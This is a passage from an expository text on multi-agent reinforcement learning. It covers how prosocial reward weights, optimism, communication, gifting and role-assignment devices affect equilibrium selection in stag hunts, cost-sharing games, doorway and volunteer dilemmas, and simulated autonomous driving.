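Game theorists call an equilibrium payoff-dominant if it gives both players a higher payoff than the other equilibrium, and risk-dominant if its action is the best reply to an opponent that is equally likely to choose either action (*Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, 2026). In an assurance game, mutual cooperation is always payoff-dominant, but it is risk-dominant only when p\* is below 0.5. The weight at which cooperation becomes risk-dominant is always midway between the greed and fear thresholds. In Game A, it is 0.375, three times the weight that makes cooperation stable.

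Risk dominance is often a better predictor of what learners do than payoff dominance. In models of large populations whose members occasionally switch action at random, the population settles on the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run, even if another equilibrium gives everyone a higher payoff. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) describes how simple reinforcement learners that sometimes act at random can similarly settle on the worse equilibrium of a stag hunt, because hunting the stag alone has such a low payoff.

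### One prosocial agent in a stag hunt

Peysakhovich and Lerer asked whether a designer who controls only one agent can still move a pair to the better equilibrium. In their stag hunt, hunting yields a high reward only if both players hunt, while foraging is safe. They proved that the basin of attraction of mutual hunting grows as either player's prosocial weight rises. They also proved that, for some weight between 0 and 1, one agent with that weight is enough to make mutual hunting the pair's only attractor.

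The first part follows from the formula for p\*, because w appears only in the numerator, with a minus sign. (A footnote in the paper reverses the condition for risk dominance, making hunting risk-dominant when p\* is above 0.5.) The second part holds because an agent whose p\* has fallen to zero hunts whatever it expects its partner to do, so the partner keeps meeting a hunter and learns to hunt as well. This works even if the partner is entirely selfish, because in a stag hunt the raw reward for joining a hunter is higher than the reward for foraging. In Game A, a selfish partner would learn to exploit the hunter instead.

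The theorem extends to games with more than two actions if every pair of actions forms a stag hunt and both players choose the same action in every equilibrium. The players then rank the equilibria in the same order, and if either player is prosocial enough, both reach the best equilibrium.

The theorem can require a very high weight. That weight is the fear threshold, (P − S)/(T − S), and in the matrix experiments P and T were equal. Hunting together gave each player a reward of 2, foraging gave 1 whatever the other player did, and hunting alone gave g, which Peysakhovich and Lerer varied. The threshold is therefore (1 − g)/(1 − g), or 1, for every g below 1. Only an agent that ignores its own reward has a p\* of zero, and it is still indifferent between hunting and foraging when its partner forages.

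The experiments used weights of 0 and 1/2. With these payoffs,

p\* = (1 − w)(1 − g) / (2 − g)

so moving from 0 to 1/2 halves the critical belief. If hunting alone costs 2 points (g = −2), p\* falls from 0.75 to about 0.38. However severe the penalty, p\* stays below 0.5 at this weight, which gives hunting the larger basin. But foraging keeps a basin too, and as the penalty grows it approaches the same size.

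The results match this arithmetic. Pairs of selfish policy-gradient learners did poorly, and did worse as the penalty for hunting alone increased. Prosocial preferences made them more likely to end up hunting together but didn't guarantee it. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, which is encouraging for a designer who controls only one agent.

### Larger groups

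Peysakhovich and Lerer then put five agents on a network. Each agent chose one action per round, played it against all its neighbours and received the average or total payoff. In a star network, where four outer agents connect only to a central hub, making only the hub prosocial greatly raised the chance that everybody hunted. In a fully connected network, a single prosocial agent had little influence, and even several did not always help.

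The critical belief suggests why. When g = −2, a selfish agent hunts only if more than three quarters of its neighbours do. An outer agent in the star has only the hub as a neighbour, so it hunts once the hub does. A hub with a weight of 1/2 needs only two of its four neighbours to hunt before it joins them, and the other two then follow. In the fully connected network, the prosocial agent is one of each selfish agent's four neighbours. Even if the prosocial agent always hunts, a selfish agent needs its other three neighbours to hunt too before hunting is clearly the better choice.

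In the last of these experiments, the weak-link game, five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5, and each receives A × (the lowest effort in the group) minus its own effort. Everyone does best if all choose 5, but any shared level of effort is an equilibrium. The agents were poor at coordinating on the best level even when all five were prosocial and A was high.

A prosocial weight has little effect in this game. If all five agents choose an effort of 2 and one moves to 3, the lowest effort is still 2, so that agent loses reward and nobody gains. An agent that gives any weight to its own reward therefore prefers to stay at 2. Prosociality can only make agents slightly more willing to risk moving up in case everyone else does too. Each agent's shaped reward mixed its own reward with the average of all five. If the two parts count equally, a unit of effort lowers an agent's shaped reward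 by 0.6 instead of 1. If A is 3 and each of the other four moves up independently with probability q, a selfish agent joins them when q is above 0.76, and an agent with equal weights joins when q is above 0.67. An agent that cared only about the average would still need q to be above 0.51.

### When hunting is a skill

The same idea was tested in four simulated two-player games, where agents had to learn how to coordinate from images of the board or screen. One was the Harvest game, played on a 5 × 5 board, in which agents decide whether to wait for plants to mature. Another was the Markov Stag Hunt, played on a board of the same size. In this game, a plant gives an agent 1 point. Agents that step on the stag together get 5 points each, but an agent that meets it alone loses points. The stag moves towards whichever agent is closer.

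In Escalation, both agents get 1 point each time they step together onto a marked square, and the mark then moves to a neighbouring square. If one agent breaks the streak, the other loses points in proportion to its length, so each further step puts more at risk for the same gain. Escalation Pong applies this rule to the Atari game. Each hit gives both players a point, and when a player misses the ball, its opponent receives a penalty that grows with the length of the rally.

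Prosocial preferences generally raised the payoffs in all four games, and higher risk lowered them. In the two Escalation games, payoffs changed smoothly with risk and prosociality, because agents can coordinate for a slightly longer or shorter time. In the other two games, pairs of agents tended to settle on one extreme or the other. Prosocial preferences helped least in the Markov Stag Hunt and in the riskiest settings of Harvest.

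One prosocial agent was useful in Harvest but made little difference in the Markov Stag Hunt, and Peysakhovich and Lerer attribute this to what untrained agents find by chance. An agent wandering around Harvest often picks a mature plant by accident, so it easily learns that waiting is worthwhile. In the Markov Stag Hunt, the agent being chased usually meets the stag first, while its partner is elsewhere. It gets hurt and learns to avoid the stag, even if it is prosocial. If its partner is also prosocial, the partner has a reason to come and help. When Peysakhovich and Lerer made the stag run away instead, agents facing fairly large penalties for hunting alone never learned to hunt, because they were so unlikely to reach it together by chance.

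In simulated worlds, the size of a basin depends on much more than the four payoffs. Making plants in Harvest stay young for longer changes what a clumsy policy earns, and so which strategy an untrained agent moves toward, even though the rewards for always waiting and always rushing stay the same. These experiments date from 2017, and later learning algorithms may explore better.

### When altruism makes the worst outcome worse

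In every stag hunt above, more prosociality either helped or did nothing. Algorithmic game theory, which studies how much selfish behaviour costs systems such as road networks, provides a warning that this is not general. The field measures the cost with two ratios. The price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. A value of 1 means that the equilibrium is optimal. (For rewards, the ratio is turned upside down.)

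In Game A, the best total is 10 raw points and mutual defection earns 6, so the price of stability and the price of anarchy both start at 10/6, or about 1.67. The price of stability drops to 1 at an altruism weight of 0.125, when mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. The price of anarchy stays at 1.67 until the weight passes 0.625. Between those weights, altruism makes the best equilibrium optimal without improving the worst one.

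It can also do harm. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, gave each player a perceived cost of (1 − v) times its own cost plus v times everyone's total. (They write α, but v avoids confusion with the selfishness level.) For two players, v = w/(1 − w), so v = 1 corresponds to a prosocial weight of 1/2. They studied three main classes of games:

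- In cost-sharing games, the users of a facility split its fixed cost equally.
- In linear congestion games, a resource such as a road gets slower in proportion to its traffic.
- In valid utility games, the group's reward depends on which resources its members cover between them, and each additional resource adds less than the one before.

The table gives the worst-case values for each class. The figures for the price of stability are upper limits.

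| Game | Measure | Formula | v = 0 | v = 1/2 | v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost sharing, two players | Price of anarchy | 2/(1 − v) | 2 | 4 | No limit |
| Cost sharing, two players | Price of stability | 1.5(1 − v) + v | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Linear congestion | Price of anarchy | (5 + 4v)/(2 + v) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Linear congestion | Price of stability | 2/(1 + v) | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Valid utility | Price of anarchy | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

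The price of anarchy for cost-sharing games with n players is n/(1 − v). Chen and colleagues bound both the price of anarchy and the price of stability for two classes of games, and in both classes the best equilibrium improves as altruism rises while the worst equilibrium gets worse.

A small cost-sharing game shows how concern for each other can create a bad equilibrium that selfish agents would escape. Two agents can each use a cheap facility that costs 1 or an expensive one that costs 3, and they split the cost if they choose the same one. If both use the expensive facility, each pays 1.5. A selfish agent would move to the cheap one to pay 1, and the other would soon follow, leaving each paying 0.5. With a prosocial weight of 1/3, each agent instead weights its own cost by ⅔ and its partner's by ⅓. Staying at the expensive facility then has a perceived cost of 1.5. Moving alone has a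 perceived cost of about 1.67 (⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 3), because the partner is left to pay 3, so both agents stay.

The cost-sharing game differs from Game A in how the partner is affected when one agent leaves the bad equilibrium. In Game A, an agent that stops defecting raises its partner's reward from 3 to 6, so caring about the partner makes leaving more attractive. In the cost-sharing game, an agent that leaves doubles its partner's bill. A designer can check any payoff table for this by finding the bad equilibria and working out whether a single agent's departure would help or hurt the others. If it would hurt them, a higher prosocial weight makes the equilibrium harder to leave.

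Altruism can raise the price of anarchy in congestion games, but can lower it when all players choose a single resource from the same set, as when jobs choose between machines. In equilibria where no player randomises, the price of anarchy in these games falls from 4/3 to 1 as the level of altruism, v, rises from 0 to 1. If players can randomise, it is at least 2 at every level of altruism.

The selfishness level cannot be used to detect these problems, because it measures only what is needed to make a best outcome stable. Apt and Schäfer prove that it is unrelated to either ratio.

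### Raising the weight, perhaps only for a while

When leaving the bad equilibrium helps an agent's partner, the obvious remedy is to increase the prosocial weight. In Game A, raising the weight from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the critical belief from 0.75 to 0.25. Peysakhovich and Lerer advise against going above 0.5, because up to that point an agent gives up its own reward only when doing so increases the total.

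Another option is to change where the agents start. At a weight of 0.25, two agents that initially cooperate half the time will learn to defect, while two that initially cooperate 80% of the time will learn to cooperate fully. A designer could get such cooperative starting policies by training at a higher weight and then lowering it. At a weight of 0.5, agents that cooperate half the time are in the cooperative basin. Once both cooperate 90% of the time, the designer can return the weight to 0.25 and they will keep cooperating, but lowering it to 0.15 would raise the threshold p\* to 0.95 and could return them to defection. The weight can never go below 0.125, because the cooperative equilibrium would no longer exist.

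Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, tested a schedule of this kind with a different temporary aid. They used an opponent-aware correction, which makes each agent account for how its present behaviour will affect what the others learn next. Their "shape-then-cool" schedule applies the correction early in training and then phases it out. Leaving it on would move the agents slightly away from the original equilibrium.

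In a stag hunt, ordinary policy-gradient learners reached cooperation from 27.0% of 441 pairs of starting policies, and opponent-aware learners from 42.6%. Phasing out the opponent-aware correction made almost no practical difference (42.5% success, against 41.25% when it stayed on), so the case for phasing it out is mainly theoretical. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the opponent-aware methods succeeded in 32–37% of cases, against 8% for ordinary learners. Even with these methods, most starting points led to the worse outcome, and results with neural-network policies were noisier.

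For a designer who trains all the agents, temporarily raising the prosocial weight is simpler than opponent-aware learning because it doesn't require a model of how the other agents learn. The two methods are worth comparing directly.

### Optimistic learning

A learner can also reach cooperation by learning less from its failures. Take Game A at a weight of 0.25, with a partner that cooperates half the time. Cooperating earns 5 or 0 and averages 2.5, while defecting earns 4 or 3 and averages 3.5, so an ordinary learner tends to learn to defect. A learner that remembers only the best result of each action compares 5 with 4 and keeps cooperating, which gives its partner time to learn to do the same.

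*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) describes lenient Q-learning as a method in which an agent estimates the value of each action, always raises the estimate after a better-than-expected result, and early in training often ignores worse-than-expected ones. The leniency fades as training goes on, because a permanently lenient agent would overvalue actions that did well by luck.

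Optimism complements a prosocial weight. In the raw version of Game A, defecting can earn at most 6 and cooperating at most 5, so optimism alone would lead to defection. Once the weight is above the greed threshold, cooperating has the higher maximum payoff. An optimistic pair might then learn to cooperate with a weight only slightly above 0.125, while ordinary learners would need one closer to 0.5.

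*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) interprets optimism as risk-seeking. In one test, two agents moved on a grid where the most rewarding meeting point carried a penalty of 10 if the other agent went elsewhere, and a less rewarding point was safer. Ordinary learners often concentrate on the safer point in such settings, but the optimistic update put most of its probability on the most rewarding one.

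The cooperative equilibrium is still risky for an agent whose partner may not cooperate. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) varied how risk-averse agents were in a stag hunt on a 9 × 9 grid. Agents received 4 each for hunting the stag together, 2 for hunting hares and 0 for hunting the stag alone. The least risk-averse teams learned to hunt the stag and received about 60, while the most risk-averse hunted hares and received about 20. Adding noise to the partner's behaviour then sharply reduced the stag hunters' rewards but hardly changed the hare hunters'. A designer who expects unreliable partners after training may therefore prefer the safe equilibrium.

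### Communication

When agents can talk before acting, a promise to cooperate is informative only if an agent that intends to defect has no reason to make it. In Game A at a weight of 0.25, a defector gets 4 if its partner cooperates and 3 if its partner defects, so it would promise to cooperate whatever it intended. At a weight of 0.5, it gets 2 if its partner cooperates and 3 if its partner defects, because it cares more about its partner's payoff. It then has no reason to mislead its partner, who can believe its promise. This holds at weights above 0.375, where T′ is less than P. With a moderate weight, agents may therefore need only a message channel to reach cooperation, although learning agents first have to work out what the messages mean.

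Communication can also help during training. Suppose two agents that normally defect each try cooperating in 5% of rounds. If they choose those rounds independently, they cooperate together only about once in 400 rounds. In the other 95% of its attempts, each agent meets a defector and learns that cooperation fails. If both experiment only when they receive a shared signal, they cooperate together about once in 20 rounds and never alone. This would also help in environments like the fleeing-stag game, where agents rarely discover the joint reward by accident.

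### Gifts between selfish agents

Prosocial weights, shared signals and a common training schedule all assume some central control. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, looked for a method that leaves agents selfish. They let each agent add a gift to its action, transferring a fixed number of points from itself to the others. An agent always earns more by taking the same action without the gift, so gifts create no new pure-strategy equilibrium in a one-shot game. Agents give only while they are still learning.

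Wang and colleagues used Peysakhovich and Lerer's stag hunt payoffs, with gifts of 10 points and 1,024 training runs per setting. The table adds the critical beliefs that follow from the payoffs.

| Payoff for hunting alone | p\*, selfish agents | p\* at w = 1/2 | Runs that ended in hunting, no gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
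| −10 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Gifts helped most where the risk was highest. They hurt slightly where it was lowest, perhaps because the extra actions made exploration harder. The benefit shrank in larger groups. With the payoff for hunting alone at −6, success rose from 7.8% to 12.1% for three fully connected agents and from 5.1% to 7.4% for four.

Wang and colleagues explain the improvement by saying that a gift reduces the recipient's risk and so encourages it to hunt. This is doubtful for a game played once, because the recipient gets the gift whether it hunts or forages, so the gift adds the same amount to both options and leaves p\* unchanged. The improvement probably comes from how the additional actions change the way the agents learn. The explanation is more plausible in a repeated game, where an agent could give in response to an earlier hunt. In Wang and colleagues' ten-round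 version, gifts raised the success rate from 0% to 19.7%.

Even with gifts, about four runs in five ended in foraging. Wang and colleagues did not test a prosocial weight with the same learning algorithm, but the critical beliefs suggest such a weight would do considerably better than gifting. Gifting makes sense mainly when the designer can add actions to the environment but cannot change the agents' preferences.

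### Newer methods that steer the learning process

Some recent methods change how agents update their policies but not their rewards. Their success rates mean little without the game's payoffs. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) reports that its method reached mutual stag hunting in all 30 runs of a game it describes as high-risk. An agent in that game gets 5 if both hunt, 0 if it hunts alone, 3 if it plays safe while its partner hunts, and 2 if both play safe, so p\* is only 0.5. Two of the other algorithms in the comparison also succeeded every time. A test with p\* at 0.9 would be far more informative.

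*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) studies selfish agents in repeated games where always defecting has a large basin of attraction. Populations whose members learn at different speeds can avoid that outcome, and randomness in learning can have a similar effect. A designer could easily try either, though neither steers agents toward a particular equilibrium.

*Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games* (Mahesh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for steering agents toward a chosen equilibrium. Each agent's own gradient is zero at an equilibrium, so rescaling or rotating the agents' learning steps doesn't change where the equilibria are, but it can change whether nearby agents move toward or away from them. The method blends two such transformations, one that keeps the desired equilibrium attractive and one that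 makes its rival unstable, according to how close the agents are to each equilibrium. It selected the better equilibrium in a stag hunt where agents could vary their degree of commitment.

The method requires the designer to know both equilibria in advance, which is rarely possible in a world like Cleanup. When each of two agents has a single adjustable number, the transformation also has to link their updates, so the agents cannot apply it separately. The method also cannot destabilize a stable competing equilibrium when the agents have identical interests, as they do at a prosocial weight of 1/2, so two fully prosocial agents that have settled into mutual defection in Game A would need one of the other remedies.

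## Deciding who acts and who gives way

In an assurance game, agents do well when they all do the same thing, and the remedies work by making each agent more confident that the others will join in. Other tasks require agents to do different things. Only one car can go first at a junction, and a group that needs one volunteer gains nothing from a second. When the agents are alike, neither the payoffs nor a prosocial weight determines which of them should act. Adding the weight can even cause agents that would all have pushed forward to all give way, which is also a failure.

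### Two agents at a doorway

Suppose two agents reach a doorway wide enough for only one. If one goes and the other waits, the agent that goes gets 3 and the agent that waits gets 1. If both go, they collide and lose 2 each. If both wait, they get nothing.

If waiting counts as cooperating, the payoffs T, R, P and S are 3, 0, −2 and 1, so this game, like chicken, has greed but no fear. The greed threshold is (3 − 0)/(3 − 1) = 1.5, which is higher than any prosocial weight can be. So at every weight, an agent wants to go if its partner waits and to wait if its partner goes.

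Suppose also that the agents play the symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which each goes with the same probability, g, and neither can gain by changing its own. This fits strangers that cannot tell which of them should go, or two copies of one policy that see the same scene. (Two agents with separate networks that meet every day would usually drift into fixed roles.) An agent is content to randomise only if going and waiting earn the same shaped reward on average:

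(1 − g)(3 − 2w) − 2g = g(1 + 2w)

This gives g = (3 − 2w)/6.

| w | Chance that each agent goes | One goes, one waits | Both go | Both wait | Average raw reward per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 44% | 11% | 44% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 28% | 3% | 69% | 0.50 |

Agents with equal concern for each other get through the doorway less often than selfish agents, but they earn slightly more because they collide less and stand still more, and a standoff hurts their scores less than a collision. At a weight of 1, each agent prefers that its partner get the 3 points, so both wait 69% of the time and earn no more than selfish agents.

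### One job and seven agents

In the second illustration, one of seven agents has to do a job. The finished job is worth 1 to each agent, and any agent who does it loses 0.5. All seven choose at the same time and again play the symmetric mixed equilibrium.

A selfish agent loses 0.5 whenever it acts, and it gains 1 only if nobody else would have acted. It is therefore indifferent between acting and holding back when the other six all hold back with probability 1/2, which happens when each agent acts with probability 0.11. With a team reward, an agent counts the benefit to all seven, so it is indifferent when the probability that the others all hold back is only 0.5/7, or 1/14. Each agent then acts with probability 0.36.

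| | Selfish agents | Team reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody does the job | 44.5% | 4.6% |
| Exactly one agent does it | 38.2% | 17.8% |
| Two or more do it | 17.3% | 77.6% |
| Average number doing it | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Average total raw reward (best possible: 6.5) | 3.5 | 5.4 |

The team reward nearly eliminates neglect, but about 2.5 agents on average do a job that needs one. The group still falls 1.1 points short of the best total, and this duplication accounts for about 0.8 of that. Agents that go further and ignore their own rewards altogether will act if there is any chance that nobody else will, so all seven do the job and the total drops back to 3.5.

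In both examples, agents that count everyone equally already act with the probability that is best for the group, as long as they all use the same probability and choose independently, so more concern for others can only lower the total. But an agreed order at the doorway would raise each agent's average payoff from 0.67 to 2, and designating a single volunteer would raise the group's total from 5.4 to 6.5. To get those gains, the agents need a way to act differently from each other.

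Learners may also avoid the problem by accepting a lower reward. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes a "climbing game" in which two agents can match on either of two equally good actions but lose points if they mismatch. A third action is safer, so learners may choose it and miss both good outcomes.

### Helping that costs more than it gives

So far the task has been worth doing, and the agents have only had to settle who does it. With a high enough prosocial weight, agents also do things for each other that lower their total payoff. Suppose each of two agents can help the other, and helping takes 2 points from the helper and gives the recipient 1. Selfish agents never help and get 0 each. An agent with weight w helps if w × 1 is more than (1 − w) × 2, so w must be above 2/3. Two such agents help each other and lose 1 point each.

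*The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action* (Heckathorn, 1996) calls this game the altruist's dilemma. Its payoffs run T > P > R > S, so universal defection is better than universal cooperation. A prisoner's dilemma becomes an altruist's dilemma when the benefit of cooperating drops below its cost. A high weight chosen for a task where help is valuable may therefore do damage if the task changes.

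The shaped payoffs show why the agents cannot easily stop helping. At a weight of 0.75, an agent gets 0 if neither helps, −1 if both help, 0.25 if only it helps, and −1.25 if only its partner helps. The agents are back in a prisoner's dilemma, with helping in the place of defecting, because each does better by helping whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither helped.

Heckathorn gives the example of a family in which the adults were spending too much on holiday gifts for one another. They put their names in a hat, and each drew one person to buy for.

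A cap on the prosocial weight prevents the loss in the helping game. An agent gives up c to provide its partner with b when

wb ≥ (1 − w)c

If w is at most 1/2, this can hold only when b is at least c, so the agent never makes a sacrifice that lowers the total. This is why Peysakhovich and Lerer advise against higher weights. They also warn that an agent with a weight close to 1 may learn a policy that is bad for both itself and the group.

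The cap's guarantee covers only one agent's choice, taking the others' behaviour as given, so two agents with a weight of 1/2 can still both wait at the doorway. The cap also rules out the weights that would remove mutual defection from Game A, so a designer who keeps to it has to rely on the other remedies for assurance games.

In larger groups, the cap on the weight an agent gives to the others' average reward is higher. A sacrifice that gives the others b in total raises the average of n − 1 agents by only b/(n − 1), so by the same argument the cap is (n − 1)/n. For seven agents the cap is 6/7, which produces the team reward. In general, no agent should give any other individual's reward more weight than its own.

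Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, borrow a similar test from biology. Under Hamilton's rule, an animal helps a relative when r × benefit ≥ cost, where r is their genetic relatedness. In their example, a lioness with a relatedness of 1/2 to her sister's starving cub should feed it if that saves the cub at a cost equivalent to a quarter of one of her own cubs. A prosocial weight w corresponds to r = w/(1 − w), so the cap of w = 1/2 corresponds to r = 1, the maximum genetic relatedness.

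For robots, Butler and Egerstedt set r to the importance of the other robot's task divided by the importance of one's own. A robot whose task is half as important as its neighbour's has an r of 2, so it will give up 2 units of its own payoff to give the neighbour 1. The neighbour has an r of 1/2, so it will not do the same in return. Both robots would over-help at this rate only if each had an r of at least 2, which is impossible because their ratios are reciprocals.

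### Cars that both yield

Driving gives the clearest evidence on mutual yielding, because researchers have built social value orientation and similar preferences into simulated cars. In *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk (2020) simulated one car trying to change lanes ahead of another that preferred to keep going. Each car planned its route by assuming which of them had priority. The researchers varied these assumptions and the starting positions, stopped each run at 10 seconds, and recorded failed runs as taking the full 10.

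| What the cars assumed | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Both: the merging car goes first | 6.25 s |
| Both: the other car goes first | 4.87 s |
| Each: "I go first" | 9.89 s |
| Each: "the other goes first" | 10.0 s |

The cars failed to finish when both yielded, and almost always failed to finish safely when both insisted. They did far better when they agreed on who would go first, whichever car it was. The choice between the two orders made a much smaller difference.

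Geary and colleagues then asked how often altruism would prevent such clashes. Their "area of conflict" is the share of possible pairs of altruism weights at which the two cars make incompatible choices. If both cars gain equally from getting their way, a car insists when its weight is below 1/2 and yields when it is above 1/2. Two cars with randomly drawn weights therefore clash half the time, with mutual insistence and mutual yielding equally likely. Social value orientation gives the same figure, 0.5. But if a designer gives every car the same weight, any two cars that meet will clash, except at exactly 1/2, where both are indifferent.

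Unequal stakes make the problem easier. If going first is worth A to one car and B to the other, the area of conflict is 2AB/(A + B)², which falls to 0.375 when one car has three times as much to gain. If the cars know each other's stakes and both have a weight of 1/2, they then have no conflict, since both prefer that the car with more to gain goes first.

In a variant that Geary and colleagues call augmented altruism, each car also takes the other's altruism into account, which reduces the area of conflict to 0.386 when the stakes are equal. In *Altruistic Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving with Sparse Rewards*, Geary and Gouk (2020) simulated 25 combinations of weights and found conflict in 13 with social value orientation and in 9 with augmented altruism.

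The improvement has a drawback that neither paper spells out. Under the augmented formula, the first car yields when (1 − w₁)A < w₁(1 − w₂)B, and the second when (1 − w₂)B < w₂(1 − w₁)A. Multiplying the two conditions shows that both can hold only if w₁w₂ is greater than 1, which is impossible. The cars therefore never both yield, and in every remaining conflict neither car yields. Where a collision is much worse than a standoff, the road could become more dangerous even though the area of conflict is smaller.

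People seem to use their beliefs about the other driver to decide who goes. Geary and colleagues had 11 participants steer a simulated car with a keyboard. Participants who heard that the automated car was more aggressive than they were tended to merge behind it, and those who heard the opposite merged ahead, although the car used the same passive controller every time. (The experiment could not produce mutual yielding, because the automated car changed its behaviour only if the participant was ahead.)

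### Cars that learn to share the road

The cars in those experiments planned their moves from known rewards. In *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) instead trained cars by reinforcement learning in crowded simulated traffic, with 30 cars at a junction without lights and 10 in a cramped parking lot. Their method uses an SVO angle to mix each car's own reward with the average reward of nearby cars, and adjusts the range of angles during training to maximise the reward of the whole population. The table gives the share of cars that reached their destination, averaged over eight runs.

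| What each car maximised | Junction | Parking lot |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reward | 60% | 61% |
| The average reward of nearby cars | 67% | 6% |
| A tuned mixture of both | 79% | 65% |
| The average reward of all cars | 0% | 0% |

Selfish cars rushed into the middle of the junction and jammed it. Cars with the tuned mixture learned to yield and queue, and to cut in when that worked.

The 6% in the parking lot is what one would expect if cars kept making way for each other, since drivers there often have to back up to let others through. But Peng and colleagues do not explain this result, and the figures would look the same if the cars had failed to learn. They attribute the zeros in the last row to the credit assignment problem.

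In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) put four autonomous cars on a highway with simulated human drivers, one of whom had to merge from a ramp. The merge failed in 74.4% of test runs when only one autonomous car was altruistic, and in 12.2% when all four were. A large difference was likely because they designed the scenario so that no car could open a gap alone. A successful merge also dominated the altruistic cars' training reward. The result is good evidence that cars can learn to divide up such a manoeuvre, but weaker evidence that they learn general concern for other drivers.

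All four cars ran the same policy but took on different roles. In one example, a car in the right position slowed down and changed lanes to open a gap, while the others sped up. Each car had a different view of the road, which was enough to break the symmetry without any agreement between them.

Toghi and colleagues also trained cars at a range of SVO angles and found the fewest crashes and failed merges at an angle between pure selfishness and pure altruism. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) likewise holds that neither extreme is best when autonomous cars share the road with human drivers.

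*ALAN* (2017) reports a similar pattern for simulated agents on foot that weighed progress towards their goals against politeness to others. In one test, ten agents started at opposite ends of a corridor wide enough for only one. Weights on politeness between 0.3 and 0.6 worked best, because one group had to back out to let the other through. Above 0.6, agents were "too deferent" and slowed each other down in every test, and at 1 they made no progress. In most of the other tests, agents had room to walk around each other and did almost as well with little or no weight on politeness.

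### What breaks the symmetry

Geary and colleagues list two ways to resolve a conflict over priority. The agents can settle their roles before they act, or the designer can change the rewards so that both prefer the same arrangement. Changing the rewards works only if something distinguishes the agents, such as unequal stakes. If the agents are identical, something outside the payoffs has to distinguish them.

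| Device | Example at the doorway | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles | Agent 1 always goes first | Labels that both agents know |
| Priority | The more important task goes first | Comparable measures of importance, and a rule for ties |
| Turn-taking | Whoever waited last time goes | Repeated meetings, memory and a way to settle the first turn |
| Convention | The agent on the right goes | A difference both can see, and the same rule everywhere |
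| Signals | A light shows which agent may go | A channel that both agents observe and obey |
| Random device | A coin toss decides | A result both can see, or time for repeated tries |

Fixed roles are the easiest option for a designer who trains all the agents. If they share one neural network, an identity number among its inputs lets them learn different behaviour. If each has its own network, roles can emerge without any help, as they did among McKee and colleagues' uniform altruists. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a survey, connects this kind of specialisation with idle agents, so a division of roles can also be a sign that some agents have stopped contributing. (Roles can be efficient and still leave one agent with all the costs, which is a division problem.)

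Roles that agents learn in training may not work with a new partner. Suppose two pairs learn the doorway game separately, and in each pair one agent learns to go and the other to wait. If one agent is then drawn at random from each pair, half the time the two will have learned the same role, so both will go or both will wait. Unlike agents that randomise, they will repeat this mistake every time they meet.

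Agents can settle who has priority without any history between them. Butler and Egerstedt simulated two robots that had to swap places and tended to block each other head-on. When one robot's task was less important, that robot backed up and took the longer way round. The helping rule still got the robots past each other when their tasks were equally important.

A convention can work between strangers if they all follow the same one. *ALAN* searched for the set of movements that got agents to their goals fastest. For two groups walking in opposite directions down a corridor, the movements it found mostly veered right, and the groups formed lanes. Veering left would have worked just as well, as long as everyone did it. Geary and Gouk note that order of arrival can settle who goes first at some intersections, and traffic lights can at others. Drivers usually have neither in a lane merge.

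When no convention covers a case, agents can settle it by signaling. *Zero-shot Transfer Learning of Driving Policy via Socially Adversarial Traffic Flow* (2023) relies on communication between cars to make traffic more efficient without a central coordinator. But if each agent at the doorway announces what it will do, the announcements can clash just as the actions did, so the agents also need a rule for resolving those clashes.

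Two agents can use randomness to decide who acts and who gives way. Suppose each announces "go" or "wait" with equal probability. If the announcements differ, the agents act on them, and if they match, the agents announce again. The chance that they still match after five rounds is 1 in 32, and the agents can't collide in the meantime because they don't act until their announcements differ.

A prosocial weight of 1/2 helps most with roles when agents assign them through random announcements. Below 1/2, each agent would rather be the one that goes, so it does better to announce "go" every time, and the announcements stop being random. Above 1/2, it does better to announce "wait" every time. At 1/2, both roles are worth the same to it, so it has no reason to bias its announcements. Agents with any other weight need a device they cannot influence, such as a public coin toss.

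*ALAN* uses randomness without any messages. Its agents make small random changes to their preferred speeds and directions and update their decisions at slightly different times, so two agents that meet head-on are unlikely to keep mirroring each other. This suits movement, where an agent can correct a small error immediately, but it would be risky where a single mismatch causes a crash.

For the seven agents with one job, a rota raises the total from 5.4 to the full 6.5, as long as no agent breaks down. If one does and the others do not notice, the job goes undone in one round out of seven (14%). If the agents had kept randomising under a team reward, the remaining six would have left it undone in only 7% of rounds. Where agents often fail and an undone job matters a lot, some duplicated effort may be worthwhile, or the rota needs a substitute for when the agent on duty does not act.

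## Dividing the gains among prosocial agents

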